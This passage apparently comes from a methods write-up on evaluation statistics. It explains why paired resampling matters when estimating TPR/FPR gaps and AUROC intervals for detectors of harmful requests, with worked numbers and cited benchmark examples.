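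Drawing the harmful and benign members separately can also make an interval too wide. Suppose a detector flags both members in 50 of 100 pairs, only the harmful member in 30, and neither in 20. Its TPR is 0.8 and its FPR is 0.5, a gap of 0.3. If we treat the two groups as independent, the standard error of the gap is √((0.16 + 0.25)/100), or 0.064. If we keep the pairs together, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 0.046. The paired error is smaller because an unusually suspicious topic raises both rates and leaves the gap almost unchanged.

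*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that treating overlapping comparisons as independent trials overstates precision, which makes intervals too narrow. The pooled AUROC on 70 pairs uses 4,900 comparisons, but each request takes part in 70 of them. For the Llama probe's AUROC of 0.701, treating these comparisons as independent would give an interval from 0.69 to 0.71. Schwarz resampled whole pairs and got 0.648 to 0.761, which is more than four times as wide.

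Even whole pairs may be too small a unit to resample if several come from one scenario. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, has 1,200 pairs in 200 groups, and the pairs in each group share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made its intervals 11% to 27% wider.
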